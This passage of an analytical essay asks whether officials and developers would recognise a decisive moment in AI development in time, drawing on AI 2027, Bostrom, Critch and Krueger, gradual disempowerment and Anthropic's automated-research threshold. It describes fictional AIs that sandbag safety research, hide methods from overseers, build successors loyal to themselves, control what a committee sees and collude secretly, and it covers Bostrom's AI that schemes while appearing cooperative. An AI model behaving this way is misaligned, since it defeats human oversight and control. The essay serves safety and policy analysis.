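| January | OpenBrain's inner circle, a few dozen US officials, Chinese spies | What the unreleased Agent-2 can do | Their own work, contact with the company, espionage |
| May | The president and his advisers | AI equal to people is probably imminent | A briefing on an early Agent-3 |
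| July | The public | A cheap AI outperforms OpenBrain's typical employee | The release of Agent-3-mini |
| August | The White House | AI now does most AI research | Months of startling progress |
| September | OpenBrain's safety team and leaders | Agent-4 may be sabotaging safety research | Tests of the model |
| October | The public, Congress and foreign allies | Agent-4 exists, and some of its makers fear it | A leak to the New York Times |

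Officials in the story hear the facts well before they accept them. OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council in February, and the president responds mainly by adding security requirements to a contract. China's leaders react faster to the same model and have it stolen. In May most politicians, journalists and academics still underestimate the pace of progress, partly because few of them have seen the newest models and partly because such fast progress sounds like science fiction. Britain's AI testers learn nothing, because OpenBrain promised only to share models before "deployment", which it defined as release outside the company.

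Kokotajlo and his co-authors assume that people recognise a turning point at different times. They expect the public to fall further behind as companies use their best models for their own research. In their scenario, the people with the most power learn enough just in time to hold a vote.

The evidence put to the committee is circumstantial. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when the company adds random noise to them, as if the model had been using some of its ability to do that work badly. Tools that monitor its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its tasks give it no reason to. The safety team concludes that Agent-4 may be misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. Other researchers reply that the tools often raise false alarms and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive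 pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that would barely slow the company down.

The committee's members thus know that their decision is important, but they don't know whether Agent-4 is misaligned.

### After the vote

Both endings share the same events until the committee votes, 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Two members changing their minds would be enough to switch the outcome.

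In the slowdown ending, the committee gets proof against Agent-4 only after it has acted. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions isolated copies about their past work. The copies contradict one another, and researchers discover that Agent-4 had learned to read the workings of AI systems and was hiding the method so it could make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

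In the race ending, the company makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 controls what evidence the committee sees. In November the members are jubilant: "Now is the decisive moment to beat China!" They are right that the moment is decisive but wrong about the opponent, because they are losing to their own AI.

The narrator of AI 2027 remarks that December 2027, a cheerful Christmas season in the story, was in retrospect probably the last month in which people could plausibly have kept control. No character could have written that in December because, as in Danto's example of the Thirty Years War, the description depends on later events. Even in 2028, only DeepCent's AI understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a secret deal with Agent-5 instead of warning anyone. A co-author told Lawfare that the misalignment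 "only becomes truly apparent when it's too late".

*AI 2027* therefore contains one turning point that its characters recognise and one that they miss. The committee scene is easier to remember, but the race ending, which the scenario treats as more likely, depends on the one they miss.

### How accurate the story has been

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the group's own predictions for 2025 with what happened. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, was 85% by the middle of 2025, and the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid progress that the scenario places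 in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computing power and staff slows as the group expects.

They have since moved their forecasts earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at writing software that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the team's dates were slightly earlier still by August. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch, who had found the scenario farfetched before its publication, wrote a year later that many of its specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

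These grades mostly measure how fast AI improved and show little about who noticed. The secret briefings and the committee are set in 2027. AI 2027 put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors now estimate that the leading American company is at most two months ahead. That affects the committee's role, because the fictional committee can slow the frontier of AI by itself only if its company is alone there. If three companies are level, three groups of people have to recognise the danger, and each has to worry that the other two won't.

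The secrecy in the story has partly come true. OpenAI and Anthropic told the American government about the cryptographic weaknesses they found in 2026 before telling the public, much as OpenBrain does. But Anthropic publicly announced Claude Mythos when it withheld the model, whereas OpenBrain tells almost nobody about Agent-2.

### Bostrom's frontrunner

Many assumptions behind such stories come from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He asked whether the first project to build an AI far more intelligent than people would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination.

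Bostrom's answer depends mostly on how fast AI improves. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would finish before the rival started if its AI went from roughly human ability to vastly superhuman ability in a week. If the same change took ten years, both projects would be partway through it together, and neither might ever dominate. Bostrom thought the fastest version could take minutes, hours or days, and warned that people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late to act.

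A project might have a decisive strategic advantage without knowing or using it. Bostrom's main historical example is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States might have used it to impose a world order by force or create one by agreement. It did neither, though it made a half-hearted attempt at agreement with a plan for international control of atomic energy. Bostrom lists several reasons why a human organisation might hold back, including confusion and uncertainty, trouble coordinating its own members, the downsides of a takeover, and goals too modest to justify the risk. He argues that these would restrain an artificial agent less. For example, copies of one AI that share the same goals need not fear betrayal by one another, as human conspirators do.

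Uncertainty about its position could seriously hinder a human frontrunner. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines decisive strategic advantage strictly, as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by opponents. To be sure it had this advantage, a company would have to know every move its opponents could make, including those involving secret projects. Takahashi also points out that a lead gained by luck can become permanent if the leader builds on it before the others catch up. A company that spent that time working out whether it was ahead might lose its lead.

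Bostrom says little about how human leaders would learn how far AI development had progressed. He expects governments to try to nationalise any project they think is close to success, but they might not realise in time that one is. In his account of how an AI might take over, the AI is the best-informed party. It improves itself, prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and acts openly only once it is too strong to stop.

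### Aschenbrenner's early few

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was about to happen, and that the rest of the world would find out later. Those few hundred had extrapolated from growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms. He thought it was strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

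He expected the US government to catch on later, and quickly. He predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 as officials saw what the models could do, and that the government would be running its own project by 2027 or 2028. He based this on the US response to Covid. In February 2020, a few people who understood exponential growth were worried, and the government seemed to be doing little. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress was spending trillions of dollars.

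The comparison with Covid favors Aschenbrenner's scenario, because Covid filled hospitals with patients nobody could overlook. He assumes that the evidence about AI will be equally obvious while there is still time to respond. The US government did take a sharp interest in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, about when he expected, but a brief ban on one model is much less than a national project.

Aschenbrenner's small group of early believers includes himself and many of his readers. A writer who thinks he has seen the turning point coming will find it plausible that others can see it too, and will tend to treat those who haven't as slow to recognize it rather than as skeptics.

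### Disasters that nobody recognises

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) treat failure to recognise what an AI system is as a category of risk. They begin with a property that they call prepotence. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through farming and industry, and if no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try.

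An AI system can be prepotent without being more intelligent than people in every way. A virus can kill a much more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and Critch and Krueger think an AI system that replicates quickly enough could be prepotent for the same reason. A system that is exceptionally good at research or at manipulating governments could also be prepotent. A test of general intelligence could therefore miss such a system.

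*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* calls a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. This is a narrower use of the word than in *AI 2027*, where a misaligned model can be fairly harmless. The paper sorts the ways such a system might come into use by asking a series of questions and stopping at the first "yes".

| Question | Type of disaster |
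|---|---|
| Was no single team mainly responsible for the system? | Uncoordinated development |
| Did the team fail to recognise that it was, or would become, prepotent? | Unrecognised prepotence |
| Did the team fail to recognise that it was, or would become, misaligned? | Unrecognised misalignment |
| Did its deployment happen without the team's permission? | Involuntary deployment |
| None of these | Voluntary deployment |

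The developers understand what they have built only in the last two cases. In the first, it may have been nobody's job to understand. Critch and Krueger imagine one group running a powerful AI system that lacks a key ability, and another group publishing an algorithm that happens to supply it. The combination is a prepotent system, though neither group has built one by itself.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* separates prepotence from misalignment because people can be wrong about either one alone. A team may know that its system is unstoppable but wrongly believe that it is safe, or may never realise that the system has become unstoppable. Failing to recognise prepotence also makes it easier to miss misalignment, since safety work based on a false idea of what a system can do will probably protect against the wrong things. A system might also become prepotent after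 its release, while its developers are paying attention to something else. The race ending of *AI 2027* is probably a case of unrecognised prepotence, because OpenBrain's leaders leave their monitoring in place and still believe they could switch Agent-5 off after they no longer can.

Detection could also get harder as systems improve. If developers refuse to release systems that look dangerous, the ones they do release will include any that hid their abilities, intentionally or not. Critch and Krueger call for a rigorous science of recognising prepotence, but say they are not predicting any of these disasters. They also worry that too many unreasonable warnings would discredit the subject. Kokotajlo and colleagues include this problem in their scenario, where people in late 2027 remember earlier fears about AI and bioweapons that came to nothing, and ignore those who suspect Agent-5.

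### No fire alarm

Even people who privately suspect that a turning point has come may not act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent.

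| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| Three students | Someone in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of students |

If each student in a group of three had acted as though alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Instead, the students apparently saw one another sitting calmly, and each concluded that the smoke was harmless.

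Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works mainly by letting people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Hearing one does not make most people very confident that there is a fire. He predicted that AI would have no equivalent, because no event before general AI arrived would create common knowledge that it was close, and that people waiting for such a signal would wait too long.

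He also argued that even the people building a technology may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he supervised the first one.

The smoke experiment lasted only a few minutes, and the students could not telephone an expert or read about the smoke in a newspaper, so it is better evidence that silence spreads through a small room than that it would last for years in a whole society. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that people often act on dangers that have no alarm, as evidence and argument build up. There has also been something like a partial alarm since then. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement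 ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made the worry much more respectable, but it did not create agreement about how near the danger was, and the three companies went on competing.

### Change without a decisive moment

Some scenarios have no turning point to recognise. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in one role after another. Governments have had to consider their citizens partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and military service. If AI comes to supply all three, that reason weakens a little each year. Each replacement may make sense for whoever makes it, and there is no single day on which humanity loses control. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario from the same year, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity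 and economic disruption gradually wear society down until it collapses. She compares this to the story of the frog in slowly heating water.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that real people would react more than the characters in both scenarios do. Because the characters hardly react, he says, the scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that makes them better. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and writers and actors have already gone on strike over AI. He expects some people to become attached to AI systems and defend them, others to resist them as a threat to their freedom, and the two groups to become political enemies.

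Jedlička calls the most extreme form of this reaction a "social singularity", a break in social life that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, a widely shared belief that superhuman AI is coming could lead people to halt it, or race towards it, before it exists. Recognition would then come before the event and might prevent it, so the recognition lag would be negative or undefined.

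This is a useful correction, since Kulveit and Kasirzadeh need to explain why billions of people would let themselves gradually lose their influence. Jedlička mentions one reason that Kulveit and colleagues give, which is that AI-assisted security forces could be strong enough to deter a revolt. His historical examples also show more clearly that people resisted than that they succeeded, and he admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He counts a reaction as a social singularity only if it becomes powerful enough to redirect AI, and people living through one may be unable to tell whether it has. He accepts that upheavals are notoriously hard to foresee, even for the people who take part in them.

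### Why writers choose characters who know

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained why it has two endings in an interview for AXRP's *50* (2026). The team wrote the disastrous ending first, then wanted to show what success might look like and which decisions separated the two. They also feared that a single ending would make them seem too confident. A forecast could give each outcome a probability, but a story needs a character to cause the difference, and that character has to know there is a choice.

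The team developed the scenario with the help of about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play a president, a chief executive or a rival government and respond to events that the organisers announce. The players therefore don't have to recognise these events for themselves. Players who are told that a model may be sabotaging its makers will not mistake this for a routine software problem, as a busy official might. Organisers have good reason to announce events, because a realistic exercise in which nobody noticed anything would teach the players little about making decisions.

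Scenario writers also have a statistical reason to include dramatic events. Lifland imagined a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always chose the most likely next step would never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one in 30 months is 60%. Writers who want a realistic amount of drama must therefore add some deliberately, even though each particular event will be unlikely. Lifland thought his team had probably included too little.

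Finally, scenarios that give advice need someone able to follow it. In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project calls "the least bad plan we currently know of". It recommends that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", so that superhuman AI would arrive over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Both governments would have to recognise the danger well before anyone could prove it. That is a lot to expect of them, as Lifland and his colleagues had already found while writing *AI 2027*. They spent some time on an ending with a slowdown long enough to be safe even if two or three months of extra research are not enough, but could not find a version that seemed realistic.

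## What misjudgement implies for such scenarios

The history of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the coding agents gives some reason to doubt that governments would recognise a danger early enough to agree on a slowdown. The argument has five steps.

1. Participants have often misjudged recent turning points in AI.
2. A decisive moment in the development of advanced AI would resemble those cases in the respects that led people astray.
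3. Participants would therefore probably misjudge a decisive moment too, or recognise it late.
4. In the best-known scenarios, characters recognise such a moment while they can still act.
5. Those scenarios are therefore less likely than their prominence suggests, and plans that begin only once people recognise the moment are fragile.

### How well the premises hold up

The known cases can't show how often participants misjudge turning points, because participants may have recognised many others correctly. But a planner doesn't need an exact rate. Well-informed people have missed enough important events that a plan should not depend solely on their noticing the next one.

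The claim that fictional characters recognise turning points is only partly true. The race ending of *AI 2027* depends on a turning point that its characters miss, and *Gradual Disempowerment* has no such point. The argument therefore applies mainly to the committee scene and to forecasts like Leopold Aschenbrenner's, in which the government realises in time what is happening.

The hardest claim to establish is that a decisive moment would resemble the known cases. Some causes of past errors would probably still be present. Abilities would improve gradually, staff would have grown used to each new version, and much would depend on how rivals reacted. On the other hand, developers and outside organisations now employ specialists to look for this kind of event, and in the autumn of 2026 they thought they might have found one.

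### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company decides which precautions its models require. One of its thresholds concerns AI speeding up its own development, the central event in many scenarios. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

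METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent months investigating this with access to Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what Anthropic told prospective shareholders over the following days.

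| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The current version of Anthropic's policy takes effect |
| 15 July | Date of the models that METR later reviewed |
| Early November | Anthropic writes that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that the July models had crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it, but calls this uncertain |
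| 10 November | Anthropic determines that it has met the threshold, judging by the models it expects to build |

If METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic recognised the crossing at least 118 days late. If Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 is right, the company declared the threshold met before any released model had reached it. Both readings are possible because Anthropic wrote the threshold to cover what it expects as well as what it observes.

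More data might not have settled the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the public version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

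Researchers can't judge the pace of progress simply from their own work. Cotra uses a simple model in which progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In this model, the effect of labour grows with its square root, so four times as much labour only doubles algorithmic progress if computing power stays the same. She estimates that doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, and hence four to nine times as much labour. She thinks the figure would now be nearer ten because the easier discoveries have been made. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. An engineer could therefore feel that everything had changed when the company's progress had only doubled.

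This episode moderately supports the claim of resemblance. Specialists knew what they were looking for and had unusual access, but their dates for the crossing still differed by months. However, they noticed the acceleration fairly soon and argued about it in public. It is too early to say whether the autumn of 2026 was a turning point.

### Recognition and the speed of takeoff

The history of misjudgement may make it less likely that the people in charge would recognise a very fast takeoff in time, but it is not evidence that AI will improve slowly. Suppose there is a 30% chance of such a takeoff and, if it happens, a 50% chance that they recognise it in time. The probability of a fast takeoff that they recognise in time is then 15%. If the history of misjudgement lowers the chance of recognition to 20%, that probability falls to 6%, while the probability of a fast takeoff that they don't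 recognise in time rises from 15% to 24%, so the total chance of a fast takeoff is still 30%.

An event can be decisive without anyone noticing it. Critch and Krueger, for example, count a system that becomes unstoppable after its release as a new deployment at that moment, because people lose control from then on just as they would if it had been unstoppable from the start. Their definition does not require anyone to know that this has happened.

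The decisive change may not have an exact date either. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that self-improvement will not begin at 8:52 on a particular Tuesday, and that people's ability to change course will probably fade gradually. He still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. People could pass that point while disagreeing about whether it was near.

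Slow recognition might make a takeoff faster, because nobody will slow down for a danger they haven't noticed. It could also make a takeoff slower, because a government that doesn't realise how powerful AI has become will not spend heavily on a race to build more of it.

### Objections and replies

People in AI scenarios mostly measure what a model can do, but they also have to judge whether it is deceiving them, how far behind their rivals are, and whether a president will listen. These judgements are at least as hard as predicting demand for a chatbot, which OpenAI got wrong with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT case is weaker evidence that people would misjudge a model's abilities, because OpenAI misjudged its popularity rather than what it could do.

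Specialists also misjudge capability and its effects. METR's team and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt knew the subject as well as almost anyone outside the AI companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

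Claude Mythos is a better counterexample, since Anthropic recognised its importance before release. Early recognition is therefore possible, and the argument can't show that participants will always miss a decisive moment. But outsiders could confirm the security flaws that Mythos found, whereas no comparable check exists for whether AI has doubled the pace of research or whether a model is hiding its goals. The case is most reassuring about dangers that a tester can demonstrate, such as an ability to break into computers.

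Another possible reply is that people now expect turning points, which most did not in 2022. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that AI able to design its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Someone watching for an event should notice it sooner. METR's findings did not surprise Mowshowitz, for example. He had believed what the companies were saying about their own progress, and was surprised that others hadn't.

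But expecting a turning point doesn't tell people which event it will be. Greg Brockman was sure that GPT-4 would change the world and still saw little in ChatGPT. People who expect the same event also disagree about the evidence for it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, called its report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Sixteen days after the report came out, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google showed models doing far worse on real work than influential forecasts implied. Jedlička points out that people respond to a situation as they interpret it, and that leading AI experts already range from very optimistic to very pessimistic. More attention to AI will bring more early warnings, but also more false alarms and more arguments about which warnings are false.

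Finally, a scenario may be a rehearsal rather than a forecast. The argument has little force against scenarios used in this way, because a rehearsal can be useful even if the event is unlikely and never happens, as with a fire drill. However, people learn only the skills they practise. If every rehearsal begins when somebody announces the crisis, officials will get better at making decisions but not at noticing when one is needed.

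### How much time a lag uses up

A rough calculation shows why even a modest delay could matter. Assume that recognition lags follow an exponential distribution, which means that someone who has not yet recognised the event is equally likely to do so on any given day. If the mean lag is *m* days, the chance of recognition within *w* days is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*w*/*m*)

Simon Willison took 41 days to call the coding models of November 2025 an inflection point. If recognition took 41 days on average, the chance of recognising an event would be about 29% within two weeks and about 89% within 90 days. The table also gives results for two other lags.

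| Mean lag | Basis | Within 14 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | OpenAI's team on ChatGPT | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| 41 days | Willison on Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | 89% |
| 118 days | Anthropic on its research threshold, if METR's suspicion is right | 11% | 53% |

AI would also keep improving during the delay. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of task models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that pace, it would grow by about 30% in 41 days (2^(41/110) ≈ 1.30), for example from 27 hours to 35, and slightly more than double in 118 days. But METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, which would give growth of only 16% in 41 days.

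The same delay would matter far more in a scenario with explosive progress. *AI 2027* imagines progress in September 2027 at 50 times the pace of people without AI. At that pace, 41 days would contain more than five years of ordinary progress.

The number of people who must recognise the event also matters. Suppose three companies each have a 29% chance of recognising it within two weeks, independently of one another. The chance that all three will do so is only about 2%, while the chance that at least one will is about 64%. A plan that lets any one company raise the alarm is therefore much less fragile than a plan that needs all three to agree. Real companies watch one another, so their judgements would not be independent, and the two probabilities would be closer together.

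The cases barely support the assumptions behind these figures. The 41-day mean comes from one man's opinion of one group of models. Even if lags were exponentially distributed, a single lag of 41 days would be compatible at 95% confidence with any mean from 11 days to more than four years. The chance of recognition within two weeks could then be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

The exponential distribution is probably wrong as well. Willison was more likely to notice the difference over the Christmas holidays than on an ordinary Tuesday in November, and investors reacted to DeepSeek almost all at once. The calculation also assumes that everybody eventually recognises the event, although some people never do. The calculation is useful mainly as a check on plans. Anyone whose plan requires action within two weeks should be able to explain why recognition will be much faster than it was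 for the coding models.

### Why measurement is getting harder

Many plans rely on measuring AI capabilities to recognise turning points sooner. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a five-hour time horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

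The measure became less precise as models improved, because METR had few very long tasks and often had to estimate how long people would need for them. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At METR's November doubling time, that interval covers 13 months of progress. If a developer had promised new precautions at a time horizon of 24 hours, then on these figures its model might already have passed the threshold or might have been nearly eight months short of it.

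In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours, close to her original figure, but on a newer and harder set of tasks. Because METR had changed the tasks, it is hard to say whether she was nearer the truth in January or in March.

Longer tasks solve part of the problem, but having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the organisation may take some time to measure a new model, or may not measure it at all, because METR has limited capacity.

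METR is more certain about the rate of improvement than about any single model's level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human testers were consistently much faster or slower than typical experts, the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the November pace, an error of that size would shift the date at which a model crossed a fixed threshold by about four months.

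Equal growth in task length also doesn't mean equal growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 30% growth calculated above is growth in task length, which doesn't convert directly into a gain in intelligence.

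A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, but much of the work that matters for AI research can't be checked this way. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models had still gone from clearly inadequate to borderline adequate within a year. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

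Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is enormous. From benchmark results, he extrapolated a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for the best models in September. He calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for work inside the company, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. He acknowledges that other researchers dispute his choice of measure, and he had almost no data from Anthropic, which might be ahead. But a company would get very different warnings from a threshold for automated research depending on which of these two numbers it used.

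### Thresholds fixed in advance

Despite these problems, a threshold has one great advantage over waiting for people to feel that something important has happened, which is that it commits them to a standard before they have a product to sell or have got used to a new ability. If Anthropic had not written down its threshold, METR could not have questioned whether the company was late to recognise that it had crossed it.

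Anthropic originally promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a more flexible system. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company also admitted that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected.

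A developer can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the company's updated threshold for automated research. An update may be an honest improvement to a badly worded threshold, but a company that rewrites a threshold shortly before reaching it loses much of the benefit of having set it in advance. Developers could reduce the temptation to do this by publishing the old and new versions together and reporting against both for a year.

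Uncertain measurements are a reason to set thresholds earlier than seems necessary. If a test can be wrong by four months and safeguards take three months to build, a developer should start building them while its best estimate still puts the danger at least seven months away. Anthropic achieves something similar by counting expected progress as well as observed progress. The drawback is that outsiders can't check a company's expectations about its own future models as easily as they can check a test result.

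No capability threshold would have flagged ChatGPT, because the model behind it was barely more capable than ones OpenAI already offered. A threshold based on the number of users might have. For example, OpenAI could have decided beforehand that ten times the expected number of users would trigger a new safety review and a message to the board. Even if the expected number had been the highest guess in the betting pool, ChatGPT would have triggered the review within five days. Nobody would have had to decide whether ChatGPT's success was important enough to act on, although the rule would not have predicted that success.

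### Duties to report

A legal duty to report could bring the facts to people who have not grown used to them and have no product to sell. According to GovAI, frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

A duty to report "significant" developments fails when a company doesn't recognise that a development is significant, which is when reporting is most needed. Reports on a fixed schedule avoid this problem. For instance, a developer could give the government the same set of figures every three months on its best models, its computing power and the share of its research that AI performs, whether or not anything seemed to have changed. Officials could then notice a trend that the company's staff had grown used to.

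The duty should also cover models the company uses only internally. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A duty limited to released models would leave the loophole that OpenBrain uses in *AI 2027*.

Secrecy limits what public reports can achieve. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That concern is reasonable, particularly if the evidence would help competitors speed up too. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about material they can't see. Naam considers the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Mowshowitz, who praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation, thinks Congress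 should obtain the full report. Giving officials confidential access would meet both concerns, provided they had enough expertise to interpret data that had puzzled METR.

### Exercises in which nobody announces the crisis

Tabletop exercises could test recognition if the organisers stopped telling players which event matters. A player acting as a national security official might receive 40 messages over a day, including benchmark results, funding news, rumours, staff complaints and routine product launches. Two would contain early signs of a serious danger, but their wording and position would not make them stand out. The organisers would record which messages each player passed on, how long this took, and how many of those messages were harmless.

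Some sessions should contain no danger. Otherwise players will learn to expect a hidden crisis in every exercise, and will do well by treating everything as suspicious. The organisers could also ask for a probability with each warning. Someone who gives a 20% chance to each of ten events, two of which turn out to be serious, has judged them well even though eight of the warnings were wrong.

The results of such an exercise would still be something like an upper limit on how well the same people would recognise a real event. The players know they are being tested, and they read one day's messages instead of months of them alongside their ordinary work. A day is also too short for anyone to get used to a model the way OpenAI's staff did. If most players missed both signs even under these conditions, their government would have good reason to stop relying on people to recognise such events.

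The organisers have to decide which two messages matter, and their judgement may be no better than the players'. They could partly avoid this problem by using real documents from cases with known outcomes, such as technical reports from a less familiar industry. An unfamiliar industry would help because players could pick out something like DeepSeek's cost figure from memory alone.

### The price of acting on every alarm

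Responding to every warning would avoid missed turning points, but it would soon take more time than is available. The imaginary expert who sorted through 5,000 AI developments in a year raised about 54 alarms, four of them correct. If a company paused development for two weeks after each alarm, it would need 108 weeks of pauses in a 52-week year. A quick second check that rejected nine out of ten false alarms and kept all the true ones would reduce this to nine pauses, or 18 weeks. No company is likely to accept even that while its rivals keep working.

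It therefore makes sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence. An ambiguous warning might justify a few days of extra testing, tighter control over who can use a model, or a call to an outside evaluator, all of which a developer can reverse if the alarm is false. A long pause would need much stronger evidence. That evidence may arrive too late, so a developer has to weigh the consequences of a false alarm against the irreversible harm that waiting could allow.

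Some precautions don't depend on anyone raising an alarm. A company can test every new model before its own staff use it, keep records that outsiders can inspect, and rehearse shutting its systems down on a fixed date each quarter. These measures take time and money even when nothing is wrong, but they work just as well if nobody realises that a particular model is special. They also suit uncertainty about dates, because they can continue for as long as they are needed, while an emergency response has to start at the right time. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is poor if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, and equally poor if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback.
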